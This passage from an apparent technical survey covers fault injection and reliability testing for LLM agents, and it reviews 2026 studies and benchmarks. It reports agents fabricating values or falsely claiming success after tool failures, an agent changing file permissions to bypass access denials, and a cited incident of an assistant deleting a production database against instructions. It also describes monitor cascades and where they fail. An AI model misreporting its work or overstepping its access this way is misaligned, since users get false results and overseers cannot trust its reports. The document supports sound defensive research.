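An operator who invents the list of faults may test the wrong ones. The MCP study, from October 2026, based its faults on problems that developers had reported. The researchers collected discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers, and GPT-4o classified 57,240 of the threads by type of failure and persistence. Most described no failure. Among the threads that described a failure with clear persistence, 91.3% involved a permanent failure, 8.0% an intermittent one and under 1% a one-off. By type, 71.2% were explicit error messages, 19.1% were wrong or unusable content, and 9.7% were delays or missing responses.

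These are shares of reported problems, not of all faults in operation. Developers rarely open an issue about a timeout that disappears on the next try, so the mix probably overstates the share of permanent faults. The paper therefore calls it a stress profile.

The injector sits between the agent and its tools. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, selects a fault according to the mix, changes or blocks the result, and records what it did. Each of the experiment's 25 tasks ran three times in every combination of two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. The models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models from OpenAI. A judge model scored the answers.

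| | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed without faults | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Runs completed with faults | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| McNemar's test for the drop | *p* = 0.039 | *p* = 0.015 |
| Task score of completed runs with faults | 3.26 | 3.68 |

"Completed" means only that the run ended with an answer. Across both models, the task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 while more than 90% of runs still completed, so a dashboard that counted completed runs would not have shown most of the decline.

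According to the paper's subtitle, scale does not improve fault tolerance. The larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score ($p$ = 0.96), but the uncertainty is wide, and the paper acknowledges that a modest effect in either direction is possible. Under faults, the larger model completed fewer runs than the smaller one in every framework, but part of that gap was already there without faults. The two models' drops in completion from faults differ by 2.2 points, with an interval from −3.0 to 7.5. The McNemar results are also less certain than they look, because the 225 pairs for each model come from only 25 tasks.

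A more basic limit is that a better model had little room to score higher. Once the injector selected a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call to every tool. In most runs, the agent therefore had no working tool from the start and could not retrieve live data, however capable the model was. The best possible result was often an honest failure, which the judge scored badly. The agent that truthfully reported the loss of its map search got zero on every measure, while another converted units from memory, called no tool and got 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The study would be more informative about safety if it reported a safe-failure share.

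Other evidence suggests that scale helps a little. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduces the ToolMaze benchmark, finds that fault tolerance improves with model size, but 3.66 times more slowly than general task execution. In the MCP study, the choice of framework seemed to matter more than size. LangChain completed 95% to 97% of runs with faults, and OpenAI's Agents SDK completed 88% to 95%. The researchers call this result suggestive, and the frameworks received different numbers of faults.

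Rabanser and colleagues found that faults did much less harm. They tested 15 models from three companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task and a fault probability of 0.2, and most models kept nearly all their accuracy. The difference probably comes mainly from how long faults persist. If each call has an independent 20% chance of failing, a single retry works four times out of five. The MCP study can't settle whether persistence explains the difference, because only 9 of its 1,905 injected faults were intermittent or one-off. Both results are consistent with agents coping well with brief faults and badly with lasting ones.

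### ReliabilityBench and its surface

Real systems have to cope with faults and awkward requests at the same time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) describes reliability as a surface $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs. Here $\varepsilon$ is the strength of changes to the request and $\lambda$ is the intensity of tool faults. Repetition alone can lower this share. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row only 66% of the time.

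The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online retail. Code checks the final state, such as whether the cheapest flight is booked for the right passenger, so the agent can get there by any route. Gupta ran 1,280 episodes with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old. Gemini's success rate was 96.88% with the original requests, 88.12% with the more heavily altered ones, and 84.0% with those altered requests when faults were added as well.

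The paper presents 96.88% as the result without faults, but this equals 155 of 160 episodes, and 160 is the number of episodes with original requests when runs with and without faults are combined. Each combination of request type and fault condition had only 80 episodes, and neither 96.88% nor 84.0% of 80 is a whole number. The combined effect of faults and altered requests is therefore uncertain.

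The comparison of fault types has a similar weakness. Success was 98.75% with timeouts only and 93.75% with rate limits only, where a service rejects calls that come too fast. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but with 80 episodes each, the difference is one failure against five. The test is well planned, but its results are limited. The surface has only six measured points, from three levels of altered requests and two of faults, all with $k$ = 2.

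### Requests that misbehave

Gupta's altered requests use synonyms, different date formats, irrelevant details or a correction partway through, but their meaning stays the same and so does the right outcome. Rabanser and colleagues also found that models differ widely in how well they cope with mere rephrasing, even when they handle technical faults well. Other defects change what the system should do, so each test request needs its own expected outcome:

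| Defect | Example | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | "Kettle came broken, money back please, A-1047" | The same refund |
| Malformed | The order number is "A-1O47", with a letter O | Ask the customer to confirm the number |
| Contradictory | The customer asks for a refund and for a replacement | Ask which one |
| Stale | A request from 25 November reaches the agents on 20 December | Pay the refund, because the request came within 30 days of delivery |
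| Incomplete | No order number | Ask for it |

Each defective request should have a clean version in the same test. Otherwise, a router that asked every customer for more information would do well on three of the five rows. The labels should also count a necessary question as a correct outcome for that turn, even though the shop has not yet paid anything. The test should then supply the customer's answer and check that the refund goes through.

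Defective input can also come from inside the company. If another team renames `delivered_on` to `delivery_date`, the order record is still complete and correct, but the lookup agent may treat the date as missing.

### What current toolkits can inject

Operators no longer have to write most faults themselves. They can use the MCP study's injector, ReliabilityBench, the testing plugin from the agent framework Strands Agents, or llmmas-otel, which Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*.

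| Toolkit | Model calls | Tool calls | Messages and user input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands plugin | Refusals, empty replies, broken JSON, invented citations, false claims of success | Errors, timeouts, truncated, missing or corrupted fields | – |
| llmmas-otel | Delays, rate limits, timeouts, network errors, malformed output | Delays, timeouts, missing tools, malformed output | Delayed, lost or truncated messages between agents |
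| MCP-Injector | – | Wrong values, wrong types, errors, delays, no response | – |
| ReliabilityBench | – | Timeouts, rate limits, partial or stale data, changed formats | Altered user requests |

None of the four lists any faults in stored memory, so the shop would have to build those itself, for example by adding a false arrival date to a ticket's history. The Strands plugin's invented citations test whether the next role, or the shop's own checks, would catch a confabulation.

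llmmas-otel marks each injected fault on the affected span of an OpenTelemetry trace, which makes it easy to find the runs where a fault fired and to compare them with clean ones. In a demonstration with ChatDev, a system of agents that writes software, Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single model call by one second. The average run took 48 seconds longer, and the median amplification was about 14. They attribute this to a delay that cascades through later steps. Ordinary variation is an equally plausible cause, because two runs of such a system can easily differ by a minute without any fault, and the large gap between mean and median suggests that a few long runs dominate.

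A toolkit is most useful for checking whether a repair worked. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a workbench where developers replay the same fault on their own agent, apply a fix and check whether the failure is gone.

### Sandbox or production

Chaos engineers prefer to test in production because they don't have to build a realistic copy of the system. This is a serious reason to test agents in production too, since a sandbox of tidy test orders will lack the strange messages and half-complete records that cause trouble. But another server can take over when Chaos Monkey shuts one down, while restarting the software doesn't undo a wrong payment by the refund agent or a false promise sent by the reply writer.

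Telling an agent to be careful is not enough protection. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The MCP study's injector is meant for staging environments (test copies of a system), injects nothing by default and tags every faked response so that anyone reading the logs can tell it from a real one.

The shop can get much of the realism without the risk by replaying recent customer requests in a sandbox, with a copy of the order database and a fake `issue_refund` that logs refunds without sending money. The sandbox should have no password for the real payment system, so that a configuration mistake can't send real money. AWS notes that a shared staging environment catches regressions faster, while a separate one limits the damage from exploratory tests.

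Some questions need to be tested in production, such as whether alerts reach the right person at night. To answer them, the shop could make `get_order` return an error for one request in a thousand, block payments for those requests, and have a person read each reply before it goes out. A few customers would wait longer for an answer. Faults that return wrong data should stay in the sandbox, because a reviewer might not notice them either.

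## What agents report when tools fail or inputs are incomplete

In the shop's degradation test, a record with a missing amount led to far more silent failures and harmful actions than a timeout did. The shop's numbers were invented, but several studies from 2026 found the same contrast in real agents. An agent usually admits a failure when the tool returns an error message, but it often doesn't notice the problem when the response looks successful and contains nothing usable.

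### Signalled and unsignalled failures

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests only what models do after a tool has failed. Its benchmark has 1,024 items from 16 fictional company systems, such as banking, stock control and medical results. Each item asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply. The model has to call the tool, and every call returns the same unusable response, so the model can't get the value from memory or by retrying. The only correct behaviour is to report that the retrieval failed.

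Each response gets one of four labels. Suppose a user asks for the balance of a bank account, and the tool returns the status `ok` with the value `#Zx!!`:

| Label | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Gives no value and blames the failed result | The account service returned an unreadable value |
| Unfaithful refusal | Gives no value and invents a reason | The agent has no access to account balances |
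| Hedged | Gives a value with a warning | The balance appears to be `#Zx!!`, but this may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is `#Zx!!` |

The refusal in the second row is false because the tool is designed to look up balances. The dishonest rate is the share of responses that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals.

The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a short prompt that told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. In the main analysis of 688 items, 97 responses (14.10%) were dishonest, and all but one of those were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

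| Response from the tool | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Value replaced by `[REDACTED]` | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | 23.3% |
| Data out of date | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error, signalled | 0% |
| Timeout, signalled | 0% |

The overall rate depends on the mix of faults in the benchmark, where two of the eight types are signalled. For the six unsignalled types, the dishonest rate is 18.8%. In a system where half of all faults came with an error message, the same behaviour would give an overall rate of 9.4%. The 0% rate for signalled faults comes from 172 runs, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 1.7%.

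The 45.3% figure probably overstates the danger. The published fabrication rates combine responses that invent a sum with those that repeat a placeholder ("the balance is [REDACTED]"). The two highest rates are for the faults that leave a placeholder or garbled text where the value should be, which suggests that many of these responses repeated that text. A customer would immediately notice the problem, but accounts software might store the text without flagging an error.

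The main analysis excludes 336 items because the tool doesn't provide the requested value. For these items, a response that says the tool can't supply the value is accurate. The judge model labelled some of these refusals unfaithful, but a human annotator checked ten of them and rejected the label each time. Anyone who labels refusals therefore needs to see the tool's description as well as its response.

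### Giving the agent a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts supplied with nine production agent frameworks. None of the prompts includes instructions for handling errors or unusable responses from a tool. They then tested three of these prompts and found dishonesty rates of 12.06% for smolagents, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 24.67% for CrewAI. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI tests used a different procedure and set of items, so they don't prove that CrewAI's prompt is worse than the 14.10% prompt.

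The proposed remedy adds three sentences to the existing prompt. They require the model to output either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a line before its answer. The model must choose `FAILED` whenever the tool has not returned a usable value, for example when the tool returns an error, an empty result or a redacted placeholder. With this addition, dishonest responses fell from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). Ninety-two items improved and one got worse.

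Two other instructions told the model to check the tool's response but gave it no status to declare if the check failed. They reduced the rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. The shop's lookup schema provides one by allowing the status `unavailable`.

The results suggest that the instruction also reduces dishonest responses to faults it doesn't name. It names most of the faults in the benchmark, but not outdated or truncated data, which caused 19 dishonest responses in 172 runs without the instruction. Even if all six remaining dishonest responses came from those two faults, their rate would have fallen from 11.0% to 3.5%.

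The status line helped less in other prompts. It reduced the dishonest rate to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and 5.81% with smolagents'. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the held-out test domains. Programs can also read the line easily. More than 99% of responses marked `FAILED` were honest reports, but 46% to 49% of responses without the line were fabrications, so the shop's coordinating program could hold back any reply that lacks one.

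However, the benchmark has no working tools, so a model could report `FAILED` every time without penalty. The shop should first run the new prompt on ordinary orders and count the false alarms. Sethi and colleagues also tested the status line only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three other models, telling the model to rely on the tool's value raised fabrication by 6 to 17 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt, so at least the effect of prompt wording is not limited to Gemini.

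### Silent ingestion

Real tasks usually involve several tools and more than one route to the answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the Carnegie Mellon study with a real file system and database, gave its agents an alternative route around each fault. Four agents completed 2,100 runs under fault conditions. Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of these runs ended with the correct result and 6% to 26% with a fabrication. The pooled results for the nine fault types were:

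| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
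| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, a truncated file contained only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000 dollars, when the right answer was 48,750.

The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data is probably too low. In 101 of the 324 runs, the fault either never fired or changed nothing, for example because the original response had only one row. If none of those 101 runs ended in a fabrication, the rate in the other 223 was about 56%. But the fabrication label covers any wrong value, so some of these runs might have failed without a fault.

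Sethi and colleagues found truncation the least harmful unsignalled fault, but here it is the most harmful. Their truncated responses stop before the requested value, so the gap is visible, whereas a sales table cut in half still looks complete.

The study calls the mechanism silent ingestion, where the agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, without a retry or a warning, and bases its answer on it. Under lasting faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. This is evidence against the rival explanation that agents retry a broken tool repeatedly, fill their context with misleading output, and invent an answer as they run out of steps.

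That comparison is weaker than it looks because a truncated response isn't a visible failure. All runs with truncated data therefore count as having few retries, which raises the fabrication rate in the low-retry group. Two other results avoid this problem. When a tool refused access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in fabrication, which repeated retries can't have caused. Whether more retries would have helped is unknown, because only 55 runs had more than one.

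The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment that kept the tool and the moment of the fault the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. All four agents fabricated more often with partial data than with a refusal, although the difference was small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% and 33%).

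Reasoning before acting seems to help agents notice the problem. Removing this step hardly changed the share of correct results but raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication to 13.7%, mostly when the fault produced an error message. With partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, presumably because the agents didn't know they were inventing anything.

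Fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication, and the model explains 3.8%. The paper's claim that fault type matters more than the model is based on this small difference. The comparison included only four models, so a different selection could reverse the order.

### Better recovery with a worse mix of failures

The safe-failure share, or the share of failures that are honest, can be calculated from the study's results. For DeepSeek-V4 it is 26.9/(26.9 + 5.5) = 83%. The last column divides fabrications by all answers that were either correct or fabricated:

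| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Safe-failure share | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 68% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 72% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 83% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 49% | 23% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost twice as often as Llama-3.1-70B. But only half of its failures were honest, compared with 72% for the Llama model, a difference that success rates alone don't show.

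The safe-failure share alone would also be misleading, because the two agents fabricated in nearly the same share of runs. In 1,000 faulted runs, Haiku would give about 300 more correct answers than Llama-3.1-70B and only three more fabrications. Haiku is clearly the better of the two, but its failures need more checking because fewer of them are obvious. DeepSeek-V4 is better than both on every measure.

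These shares are probably slightly too high because the study counts a run as an honest failure even if the agent produced no answer. Giving no answer is safer than inventing one, but it leaves the customer uninformed.

One experiment also raises doubt about what should count as recovery. When the researchers let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing permissions was a clever repair in the test, but if the shop's lookup agent unlocked a record that someone had deliberately restricted, the shop would have to treat it as a security incident.

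### A checking cascade and what escapes it

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also built a monitor that checks each final answer before the agent can submit it. In an early version, a language model decided whether an answer was fabricated. It rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 and 46 of its 118 rejections), because it couldn't verify the content. The final version relies mainly on code, and uses a model only for the last check:

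1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to state its result again.
3. **Recomputing.** For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the figure from the retrieved rows and rejects a mismatch. This has to happen before the grounding check rejects anything, because a correct total may appear in no tool output.
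4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

The agent can revise its answer once after a rejection, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily ruin correct work. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also advises the agent during the run after an error appears.

| | No monitor | Cascade without the drift check | Full cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
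| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Fabricated with partial data | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

Fabrication fell for all four agents, but Claude Haiku's correct results also fell by 5.7 points, perhaps partly because the recomputing step misread some tasks and rejected correct answers. Sonnet 4.6 is stronger than any of the agents, so its advice may account for some of the gain.

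The cascade works least well on faults where silent ingestion is most common. In 224 of 324 runs with the partial-data fault, the monitor never acted because no error appeared to trigger it. The code checks can't help much either. Suppose a customer returns an order of three items, but `get_order` delivers only two, priced at 84.00 and 30.00 euros. The refund agent reports a total of 114.00 euros. Both prices are in the tool output and the sum is right, so the answer passes the checks and the customer is refunded too little.

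Checking the tool's response before the agent receives it would work better. If the order record includes the number of items, ordinary code can compare that number with the list and return an error when they differ. Validating the response against a schema could catch a missing amount in the same way. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning unsignalled failures into signalled ones like this, though they haven't tested it.

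In the same study, two judge models sorted 216 runs into behaviours such as retry loops, drift and fabrication, and agreed on only 67% of them (kappa 0.58). They agreed on 94% (kappa 0.91) when they compared final answers with the known right answers and used only three labels (correct, fabricated or honest failure). All the judges were Claude models, so some of this high agreement could come from shared errors.

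### Noticing a fault and finding another route

ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail*, tests whether agents can replan. Its 400 tasks need chains of five to 15 tool calls, and most offer alternative tools for some steps. The injected faults are either explicit (signalled) or implicit (unsignalled), and either one-off or permanent. After a permanent fault, the agent has to use another tool. If there is none, it has to stop, and stopping counts as success.

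The researchers ran each task with a standard prompt and again with a prompt that warned of tool failures and explained how to recover. The table has the success rates for two of the nine models:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Explicit, one-off | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
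| Implicit, one-off | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Implicit, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

The fourth row is the most striking because a single repeated call would have returned the right data. Across all models with the warning, agents recovered from 81% of explicit one-off faults but only about 28% of implicit ones, so they could recover but often didn't notice that they needed to.

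The warning in ToolMaze helped much more with implicit faults than the instruction against inventing values helped with partial data in the Carnegie Mellon study. The ToolMaze prompt tells the agent that tool results may be faulty, while the other prompt tells it only to be honest about what it knows. ToolMaze's wrong values may also be easier to spot. One of the paper's examples is a negative stock count.

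Agents did best on tasks where one tool could simply replace another, and worse on tasks with no alternative or with many interacting alternatives. The paper's ratio of 3.66 for the effect of model size comes from a straight-line fit to six open-weight models, so its exact value is uncertain.

### When a visible error is not enough

Agents don't always take the right next step, even after an explicit error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the position of an error message in the conversation can change what an agent does. Each message is marked as coming from the user, the model or a tool, and an error normally arrives in a tool message. When the error stayed in the tool message, five of six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases after a temporary failure, although retrying was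 the right response.

Woo and colleagues then moved the error into a note in the user's earlier message, removed the failed call from the conversation, and added a sentence of guidance, for example that a retry should work. This restored most of the missing retries, but it also made Llama-3.3-70B far less likely to stop after errors that no retry could fix. The model correctly stopped in 95% of these cases with the original conversation, but in only 2% with the failed call removed. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time.

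Without the two Llama models that had this problem, the two versions performed almost equally. The best message position for one model may be bad for another, so the position is worth testing on the model in use.

The researchers built the second version into the software that serves the models. It raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones, but had no measurable effect on another benchmark that includes silent corruption. The software has to infer the kind of error from its wording, and it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A program given the kind of fault did 17 to 19 points better. The shop's coordinating program calls `get_order` itself, so it could usually report whether a failure is temporary.

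In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access, leaving the agent with no data for the result file it had to write. Without the added note, the agent wrote an invented file in 5 of 12 runs. With the note, it wrote none and reported the problem every time. Only five results changed, too few for McNemar's test to rule out chance (*p* = 0.06). The invented files are still a concern, because they show that a clear refusal did not always stop the agent from fabricating data when the task required a file.

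Pressure from the user can have the same effect. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. The failures included missing attachments, refused access and crashed programs. People labelled the responses, and counted a false success when a response claimed that an unavailable action or check had succeeded:

| Model | No special instruction | Four required fields | Told to be transparent |
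|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 2.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Most of these false successes came from two of the five kinds of prompt. For Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron together, the rate was 85.0% when the user insisted on a definite choice. It was also high when the user asked the agent to conceal the failure (at most 57.5%, judging by the overall average). With neutral prompts it was close to zero, which agrees with the zero that Sethi and colleagues found for signalled failures. However, each kind of prompt had its own tasks, which may explain part of the difference in rates.

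The middle column of figures is for a prompt that requires four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. Like the `retrieval_status` line, it gives the model a place to report failure, and it cut false successes from 22.8% to 0.8% overall. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models weren't simply refusing to help. But because no tool in the benchmark worked, the study can't show whether the fields would make an agent report failures that hadn't happened. The labellers could also recognise the four-field format, and the paper reports no check of agreement between labellers.

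The shop's degradation test should therefore include messages from impatient customers. After the same database error, the agent might answer a polite question honestly but invent an answer when the customer writes "just tell me yes or no".

### Stronger and newer models

Anthropic has tested what its models do when a request needs a tool or an attachment that isn't there. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists these scores from April, where higher is better:

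| | Best earlier model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 61.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 84.8% |
| Missing context | 80.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 93.8% |

Earlier models often invented both a tool call and its result, as if a database had returned it. Mythos Preview more typically reported that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. The improvement is large, but if the scores measure the share of honest responses, about 15% of requests with a missing tool still did not get an honest response.

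Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has no separate score for missing tools. The nearest measure comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions in which another model probes for bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous models, and it made fewer false claims of completion. These scores are useful for comparing models but aren't rates a company could expect in production.

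Anthropic also used a classifier to check the model's training runs for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On comparable tasks, the rate was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison. The true rates are higher, since the classifier flags only clear cases. In rare cases, the model also invented information during Anthropic's own use of it. In one case, Fable 5.1 had to count alerts that no person had answered. It claimed that a user had told it "well done Claude!" and reset the counter.

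Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it had identified as false if the operator instructed it to and the harm seemed low. In a refund system whose instructions reward quick, confident replies, the model might therefore be less honest than it is by default.

Most of the fault experiments used smaller or older models than these:

| Finding | Most capable models tested |
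|---|---|
| No dishonest reports of signalled errors in simple lookups; the `retrieval_status` line | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Silent ingestion; the checking cascade | DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| The position of error messages | Open models with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Poor recovery from implicit faults | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| False success under pressure; the four required fields | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra |

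None of these studies included Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The exact fabrication rates are the results least likely to hold for current models. The results on message position are also doubtful because they varied so much between models of similar size. The gap between explicit and implicit faults is more likely to hold. It appeared in all nine models tested in ToolMaze, including GPT-5.5, and even a stronger model can't tell that a tool has silently left out rows unless something else in its input reveals it.

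## Faults in actions and in messages between agents

An agent can safely repeat an order lookup that times out, because reading a record twice changes nothing, but repeating a refund could pay the customer twice. When `issue_refund` times out, the payment service may never have received the request, or it may have paid the customer but its confirmation was lost. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, although they call for different responses. A test therefore has to control what happens in the payment system as well as what the agent sees.

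### Retrying a payment safely

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but paying 84.00 euros is not. A developer can make the payment idempotent with an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. The coordinating program creates a key such as `refund-A-1047` and sends it with the request, and the payment service stores it with the result. If another request has the same key, the service does not pay again and returns the first payment's reference.

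The table compares four responses to the timeout:

| The first request | Retry without a key | Look for a payment, then retry without a key | Retry with the same key | Report a failed refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid the customer, but the confirmation got lost | 168 euros paid | 84 euros paid | 84 euros paid | 84 euros paid, report false |
| Never arrived | 84 euros paid | 84 euros paid | 84 euros paid | Nothing paid, report true |
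| Arrives late, after the agent has responded | 168 euros paid | 168 euros paid | 84 euros paid | 84 euros paid, report false |

Only the retry with the same key pays the right amount in every row. Checking for an earlier payment before retrying still helps, and *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that it significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting tested. But it can't detect a payment that hasn't happened yet. The shop's own check for an earlier refund can also miss one if the shop's payment records depend on the lost confirmation.

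*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) measured how much keys help by comparing agents' behaviour with a ledger of what actually happened. When every tool that changes data accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry. Automatic retries in the client software cut the share of runs with exactly one action from 72% to 50%. That share was highest, at 99%, when ordinary code attached a key to every call that changed data.

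The choice of key should not be left to a model, because the wording of a label can change which key it picks. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered agents a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time.

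### What recovery needs besides a key

Suppose the coordinating program crashes just after the payment. The key would prevent a second payment, but the restarted program may not know that a refund was in progress, or what to tell the customer. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this situation in November with software that carries out agents' tool calls on a small ticket database. The full version has four relevant parts:

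1. It writes each intended action to a ledger before sending it.
2. It sends the action with an idempotency key, which the database respects.
3. It records the result in the ledger.
4. After a crash, it asks the database whether each unfinished action took effect. Xu calls this step reconciliation.

Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 cases and replayed them under ten classes of fault, including crashes before and after the action, lost responses and repeated requests. There were 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux. A separate record in the database showed what had really happened. The counts below were the same on both platforms:

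| Version | Repeated actions | Actions with no final ledger entry | Outcome unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simpler versions, each | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full version without the ledger | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Full version without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

In the last row, which is the basis for the paper's title, the key prevented every duplicate, but the software still couldn't determine whether any of the actions had happened. Removing the ledger lowered successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. Neither of these two versions lost an action, meaning reported it as done when it wasn't (0 of 200 each).

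The title is slightly too strong, because the tested software never resends an unfinished action. If it did, and the database returned the original result, the retry would reveal the action's outcome. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists such a retry as one way to resolve an unknown outcome. The ledger would still be necessary, because a program can't resend a request without a record of it.

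In a later test with lost or delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 could change a case only from one particular status to another, so the database rejected the second attempt. This suggests a simpler way to protect the shop, which is for the payment service to refuse a second refund for the same order.

The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On Windows that was still three per second, far more than the shop needs for 400 refunds a month. A more serious problem is that the software left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it couldn't save its evidence.

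These numbers don't predict failure rates in production. Xu built the software, the database and the faults, and no model had to decide whether to retry. Most results are all or nothing, and they resemble repeated passes of one software test more than thousands of independent observations.

### Successful calls in a failed workflow

A workflow can also go wrong when every call succeeds. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight it can't return.

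Their catalogue has eight such anomalies. The examples here apply them to the shop:

| Anomaly | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | Unknown outcome | The shop pays the same refund twice |
| Missing effect | Unknown outcome | The program assumes that a payment went through and closes the case, but the customer got nothing |
| Orphaned compensation | Unknown outcome | The program takes back a payment that it may never have made |
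| Residue | Order of steps | The agent cancels a return after booking a courier that it can't cancel |
| Premature effect | Order of steps | The customer receives a confirmation, and then the finance department rejects the refund |
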